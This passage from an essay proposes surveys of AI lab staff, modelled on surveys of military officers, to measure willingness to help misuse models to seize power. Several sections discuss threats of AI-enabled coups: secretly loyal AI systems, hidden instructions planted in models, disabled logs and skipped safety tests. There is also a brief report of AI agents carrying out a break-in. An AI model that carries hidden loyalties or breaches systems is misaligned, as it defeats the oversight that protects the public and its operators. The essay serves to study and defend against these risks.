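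The outside body should also publish on a fixed date. Steinbrecher and colleagues surveyed soldiers in late 2022 and finished writing in December 2023, but the full report is dated 2025. In September 2025, an interviewer asked Leonhard what had changed since the study, and she said she could only guess.

The United States regularly surveys its forces, but not about their party loyalties or political attitudes. The Pentagon's post-election survey is mainly about voting, and its unit climate surveys have focused on matters such as leadership, cohesion, harassment and discrimination. Bryant and Swaney's survey at National Defense University was meant to become annual, but they and Urben appear to have published no waves after March 2020.

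The cheapest improvement would be to add a few questions about conduct to one of the Pentagon's surveys. For example, the Pentagon could ask whether, in the past twelve months, a superior had urged the respondent to support a party or had insulted an elected leader in front of subordinates. Specifying the period, as the German researchers did, avoids the problem with Urben's question about whether people had *ever* seen such remarks. These questions also concern the norm itself, and respondents could answer them without revealing their party.

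### How monitoring could do harm

An administration could use the results to purge people it distrusts. Leaving very small groups out of the tables, as Steinbrecher and colleagues sometimes did, would make individuals harder to identify, but an administration could still misuse accurate results for large groups. A defense secretary who learned that one war college had unusually many officers from the other party could replace its faculty or stop promoting its graduates without knowing how any one person had answered. Publishing party figures only for the whole officer corps would make such targeting harder.

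Fear of such uses would also distort the data. Suppose that, of every 100 officers who answer a survey, 55 are Republicans, 20 are Democrats and 25 are independents. After a round of dismissals, half of the Democrats stop answering out of fear. The Republican share rises from 55% to 61% and the Democratic share falls from 20% to 11%, although nobody has changed parties or left the military. Researchers could easily mistake this for a shift to the right in the officer corps. Publishing response rates by rank and branch would give some warning, but would not show that Democrats in particular had stopped replying.

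If the Pentagon judged commanders by their survey results, the results would soon become less reliable. For example, if it ranked bases by the share of troops who had heard a superior make partisan remarks, a commander could improve his base's rank by stopping the remarks or by letting the troops know which answer he preferred. A commander who took the problem seriously might even see his base's rank fall at first, because his troops would have learned to notice such remarks. The results should therefore not affect any commander's evaluation.

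Not monitoring also carries a risk, because people will argue about the military's politics with or without good figures. In the German survey, 20.5% of the public believed that the Bundeswehr contained more extremists than society at large, compared with 4.4% of soldiers. Before 2022, neither group could check its belief against a comparable survey of soldiers and the public. A US survey of officers' party loyalties would be most useful if it began before the next dispute over dismissals, since researchers cannot collect the earlier figures afterward.

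## Which methods could work for AI lab staff

Elected governments worry about officers' politics because armies can decide who rules. Some writers on AI think a few technology companies could soon have similar power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, warns that one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

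Coups have needed many helpers, and they can fail if enough soldiers and officials refuse to take part. A leader who replaced these people with AI systems loyal only to that leader would no longer need human supporters. The report also warns that the head of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to him or her.

Staff at the labs that build the most capable models would then be among the last people able to refuse. Some train the models, some test them for hidden behavior, and some control access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Lab staff could block a plot or help with one, and a few could start their own.

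### The attitude to measure

The attitude that matters is an employee's unwillingness to use the company's models, or help anyone else use them, to gain power that the law does not allow. The person gaining power could be a politician, a company executive or the employee. Helping includes switching off logs, skipping a safety test or keeping quiet about a hidden instruction in a model.

Obedience is a weaker safeguard in a company than in an army. An officer who obeys lawful orders carries out the decisions of elected civilians, but lab staff answer to executives whom nobody elected. An obedient engineer could give a plotting executive the help they need, so a survey of loyalty to the company would measure the wrong thing.

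Party identification is also a poor substitute. Lab staff have no norm of nonpartisanship, and their employers accept that they take sides. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says employees may donate to candidates and advise campaigns in a personal capacity. An engineer who gives the legal maximum to Democrats every year may still be quick to report a colleague who rigs a model in the party's favor, and an engineer with no party may want absolute power for himself.

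Party preferences would matter more if nearly everyone with access to the weights favored the same party, because fewer of them might object to helping it. Researchers would still have to find out whether people who prefer a party would break the law for it.

### Evidence on lab staff's politics

Most of the evidence comes from donations. *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, an analysis of federal records by the AI news site Transformer, counted 302 donations worth more than $880,000 from Anthropic employees and 162 worth more than $300,000 from OpenAI employees by the end of March 2026. The Anthropic donors gave an average of more than $12,500 each, so there were only about 70 of them.

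These records have the usual flaws of donation data. For example, Transformer found that $17,500 of the OpenAI total, almost 6%, came from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024.

A few very large gifts can also make a company's staff look more united than they are, or make them appear to support a side that most of them oppose. Transformer's later count of donations to AI-related races and groups lists $5.29 million from individuals at Anthropic, but six people gave 78% of it. The count lists $12.6 million for OpenAI, of which $12.5 million came from the company's president, Greg Brockman, and went to Leading the Future, a group that opposes many AI regulations. Nearly all the other OpenAI donations went to two candidates who favor regulation, Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in San Francisco.

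Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found the same split in records from January 2025 to June 2026. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores a total of $86,000, while Leading the Future's network spent $6 million against him. At Anthropic, 45 employees gave Bores $254,000, and chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a group that supported him. Executives' donations were therefore a fair guide to how staff donors gave at Anthropic, but a misleading one at OpenAI.

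Figures for a company can combine its own political spending with that of its executives. Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's political money, attributes $199 million to 18 AI-related companies, 25% of it to OpenAI. But OpenAI said in June that it had given nothing to candidates or super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). OpenAI's share is about $50 million, the amount that Mission Local reports Brockman and his wife gave to Leading the Future and a pro-Trump group. Anthropic, by contrast, has spent its own money, with Transformer listing $40 million from the company to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules.

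The donors appear to favor Democrats. Transformer lists roughly $780,000 in donations from Anthropic employees to individual candidates, all of it to Democrats. About 7% of the $274,451 it lists from Google employees went to Republicans. However, these lists cover only races in which AI was an issue, and Bores and Wiener both wrote state AI laws. Some Anthropic money also went to a super PAC that backs Republicans who favor AI safety rules. Donors interviewed in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) said that party was not their main motive and that they feared industry spending would silence candidates.

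The Google list also appears incomplete. It includes no gifts to the Public First super PAC, although Mission Local found that a software engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, had given the PAC $250,000. The donor may have named DeepMind rather than Google as their employer, or the list may predate the donation.

Open letters cover more people than donation records do. In July 2026, employees of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development if necessary. A copy of the signer list made on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

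Signing this statement took little courage, because the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Even so, 267 signers, or 24%, stayed anonymous.

In an earlier, riskier letter in February, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. About half of the first 450 or so signers stayed anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The difference between the two letters suggests that more people hide their names when they oppose their employer or the government, though the letters also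 involved different companies and causes.

The February letter is closer to the attitude that matters, since its signers objected to particular uses of AI by people in power. It had nearly 900 signers by March, according to Fortune (2026). But a letter shows only who agreed to sign, and those who did not may have disagreed, feared reprisal or never seen it.

Surveys of AI researchers do not fill this gap. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, many of them academics, but asked mainly when AI would develop various abilities and how dangerous it might be. No researchers appear to have published a survey of a defined sample of lab staff on whether they would help someone use a model to gain power illegally.

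### What "some employees" leaves out

A dispute about Anthropic in November 2026 showed how little outsiders know about lab staff's views. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a consensus among "some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. It relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

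An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Neither side gave a number. In a company of 5,000 people, 50 employees who share a view and often talk to each other could easily seem like a consensus to a reporter's sources, but they would be only 1% of the staff. The sources' description would also fit a company where most people held the view. Amodei's reply describes his own opinion, and the way Anthropic trains Claude is weak evidence of what its employees privately think.

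The reported view also combines several beliefs. One person may expect people to hand power to AI and dread that outcome. Another may want a legislature to let AI run more public services once it runs them better than people do. A third may be willing to bring about a handover secretly, without anyone's consent. Only the third person's attitude threatens elected government in the way *AI-Enabled Coups* describes.

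Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles but that people "don't always think it's good". He calls it a "silent consensus". If employees do keep quiet about the view, they may misjudge how many of their colleagues share it, just as officers can misjudge support for the nonpartisan norm. A survey should ask separately what people expect, what they would approve of, and what they think their colleagues would approve of.

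### Comparing the methods

The methods researchers have used with officers would work very differently in an AI lab. The table gives a rough judgment of each method. The sample sizes assume that a study covers one whole company or several, and the figures for vignettes and list experiments use the formulas given earlier.

| Method | Access | Candor | Sample size | Risk to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
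| Direct survey | Needs a staff list or the company's help | Poor for admitting bad intentions, better for opinions | About 400 for a margin of 5 points | High if anyone can trace answers |
| Norm questions | Same | Fair, but staff know the approved answer | About 400 | Low |
| Reports on colleagues | Same | Fairly good | Large, since several people may report one incident | High for colleagues in small teams |
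| Vignettes | Same | Fairly good | About 1,500 to detect a 6-point bias | Low |
| List experiments | Same | Good if people trust the method | About 38,000 for a margin of 2 points | Low |
| Public records | Needs no permission | Real conduct, but only lawful conduct | Small and limited to donors or voters | High, because records contain names |

List experiments are the least practical, even though they protect respondents well. If 1,500 employees took part, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The share of staff who would help with a coup is presumably far smaller than that, so the survey could not distinguish it from zero.

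Researchers can get public records without asking anyone, but the records measure party and policy preferences. A list matching these records to lab staff would also be as open to misuse as a list matching them to officers. Curi reports that Trump allies have opened a "new front" against Anthropic and safety advocates, which makes misuse more of a concern.

Staff reports about colleagues could identify the people they describe, because teams at a lab can be very small. If a survey shows that someone on a team of six has talked about taking the model weights, managers will try to work out who it was. Researchers should publish these answers only as combined totals across several companies, or ask about incidents without recording the team.

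Norm questions look more useful in a lab than in the military, because West Point cadets have learned the approved answers about politics, while companies may not have taught staff any rule about helping an executive seize power. Answers about what colleagues would do also matter in themselves, because a person considering such a plot has to guess whether colleagues would report it, and may give up if nearly everyone says they would.

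The organizers of the February letter made a similar point about the Pentagon's pressure on Google and OpenAI, writing that the strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). It has become harder for Google employees to learn each other's views because the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after employees protested against Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon contract, according to a person quoted by Fortune (2026).

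A direct survey with a few norm questions and one vignette is therefore the best combination for a whole company.

### Three questions and a vignette

The following questions avoid party and can fit into a survey of a few minutes.

1. Suppose a senior colleague asked you to give a model a hidden instruction to favor that colleague's interests. What would you most likely do? (Refuse and report it; refuse but not report it; do it if the company's lawyers approved; do it; prefer not to say.)
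2. Of ten colleagues with the same access as you, how many would report such a request?
3. In the past twelve months, has anyone asked you to get around a safety or security check and to hide this from the people responsible for it? (Yes; no; prefer not to say.)

The first question distinguishes people who would report the request from those who would only refuse it. Refusing alone may not stop a plot, because the senior colleague can ask someone else. The question includes the answer about lawyers because many people would not consider themselves plotters if someone in authority had approved the request. That answer is also easier to choose than "do it", so it may attract people who would do it but not admit that.

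Comparing the first two questions could show whether staff misjudge each other. If 85% say they would report the request but respondents guess, on average, that 40% of their colleagues would, publishing the result could make people more willing to speak up. The gap could also mean that respondents overstate their own willingness to report and judge their colleagues more accurately.

An increase in "yes" answers to the third question from one year to the next would be worth investigating, though a "yes" does not prove a plot. An impatient manager may want to skip a slow review before a product launch.

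A vignette can test whether people apply the rule evenly. Half the staff would read the version with a Republican candidate and half the version with a Democratic one:

> The result of a close presidential election is in dispute. An executive at an AI company asks an engineer to give a private team the company's most capable model with its safeguards and usage logs switched off. Company rules forbid this, and the board does not know. The team will use the model to help the [Republican/Democratic] candidate take office. The executive says the other candidate would be a danger to the country. How acceptable would it be for the engineer to agree?

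Respondents would choose from five answers, from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable". The scenario mentions the company's rules and the board because critics faulted the survey of West Point cadets for not saying whether an order was lawful. It includes the executive's excuse because people who abuse power often believe they are preventing something worse. Without the excuse, the answers would reveal little, since almost everyone can reject an obvious abuse of power.

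Asking about "an engineer" is safer for respondents than asking what they themselves would do, but it measures their own intentions less directly. The experiment also cannot detect a bias toward the company. Another pair of versions could test for this by replacing the candidate with the company's chief executive in one version and the head of a rival company in the other.

### Sixty people with access to the weights

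A company-wide survey mostly measures the attitudes of people who could do little harm, such as recruiters and sales staff. The people who can copy a model's weights matter much more, but there may be very few of them.

Suppose a lab has 60 such people. Researchers invite all of them to take the survey, 42 answer, and none admits being willing to help someone misuse a model to gain power. The observed rate is zero, and the usual formula for the margin of error gives zero too, which is plainly wrong. A better method is to look for the highest rate *p* at which 42 honest people would still have a 5% chance of all saying no:

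(1 − *p*)⁴² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 0.07.

Among people like the 42, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 7%, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers. If all 60 had answered, the limit would be about 5%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 answers, five times the number of people with access.

The calculation treats the 42 people who answered as a sample from a larger pool, such as everyone the lab might hire for these jobs. For the lab's present staff, the 18 who did not answer are the bigger problem. Suppose they were a random 18 of the 60 and everyone who answered was honest. If only one of the 60 was willing to help, the survey would miss that person 30% of the time. It would miss all of them about 9% of the time if there were two, and 2% of the time if there were three. The survey would thus be good evidence against three or more willing people,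 but not against one or two.

Nonresponse is unlikely to be random. Someone planning to steal a model has a strong reason to ignore a survey about stealing models, but a loyal engineer may also ignore it because they are busy. Based on the survey alone, anywhere from none to all of the 18 nonrespondents could be willing to steal a model.

Dishonest answers weaken the result further. If only half of the willing people would admit it, the 7% limit rises to about 14%. If none of them would, the 42 denials are no evidence of the rate.

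Other methods would do even worse in such a small group. A list experiment with 42 people would have a margin of error of about 60 points, and a vignette could reliably detect a bias only if it were about 37 points or larger.

One person may be enough to cause a disaster, so no survey result could justify trusting all 60. The lab would still need technical limits, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights and keeping logs that neither of them can change. A survey can help the lab judge how well these limits would work. If most of the 42 say they would approve a senior colleague's request without asking why, requiring a second approval adds little protection.

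Researchers should also decide in advance whether they are measuring a group or screening individuals. A company may have good reason to vet people before giving them access to model weights. But people who know they could lose their access over an answer will give the safe one, and the survey will be useless for learning about the group.

### Who should run the survey

A lab could easily survey its own staff, but it would have strong reasons not to publish a bad result. Staff might also have to refuse orders from the lab's executives, so an employee asked whether she would report the chief executive may worry about who will read her answer.

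A government agency would have more authority, but officials are possible plotters too. *AI-Enabled Coups* lists government and military leaders among those who could replace human personnel with loyal AI systems. A file showing which lab staff would resist a president would be very useful to one who expected resistance. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) also describes staff as an obstacle to deals between the labs and Washington. For example, researchers complicated Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon, which would give officials a motive to identify them.

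A university or an independent research body is the best choice to run the survey, with each company forwarding the invitations, as suggested for the military. Surveying several labs at once would make the groups larger and individuals harder to identify. A company would also find it harder to drop out quietly after seeing its own result.

The outside body should not receive donations from the labs or depend on them for future work. Some staff may distrust researchers who have taken a public position on AI regulation, which is a problem in a field where many safety organizations share donors and former colleagues. Publishing the questions, the number of staff invited and the response rate would let people outside the field check the work.

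### Employment law, privacy and reprisals

Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in California, where sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers from controlling employees' political activities or using threats of dismissal to influence them. These sections do not ban every question about politics, but a company that asked staff about their party and later dismissed some of them would struggle to show that the answers had played no part. Leaving party out of the survey avoids this problem.

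California's privacy law also lets employees of large companies see and delete much of the information their employers hold about them. Google DeepMind is based in London, and British data protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive. British regulators also doubt that employees can freely consent to a request from their employer. Answers to questions about misusing a model may not count as political opinions, but answers to the vignette about an election come close. The simplest protection is for the outside body not to record who answered, since a court cannot order it to hand over names it never had.

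Legal rights may not reassure staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. The company said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

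The researchers said OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

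Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, especially when its models could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule with good intentions. Whichever account is right, an employee who thinks a colleague lost his job over a conversation with an approved outside evaluator may decide that answering a university's questionnaire is too risky.

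Some lab staff are much harder to intimidate than officers. According to Curi, the most sought-after researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and often criticize company strategy in public. Brockman dropped a planned second $25 million gift to Leading the Future after some researchers openly criticized the group. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

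Outsiders hear most from these people, who may be a poor guide to the rest. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors are a subset with strong opinions, money and "presumably" job security. A junior engineer whose visa depends on her job, or a contractor who guards the servers, has much more to lose. A survey that offered respondents weak protection would get most of its answers from famous researchers, even though a plotter might find it easier to pressure the contractor.

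Before invitations go out, each company should therefore promise in writing that taking part does not break a confidentiality agreement and that it will not try to identify respondents. The survey should not ask for technical secrets or include open text boxes, where someone might reveal one by accident. It should also explain where to report a real plot, because researchers cannot follow up an alarming "yes" from an anonymous respondent.
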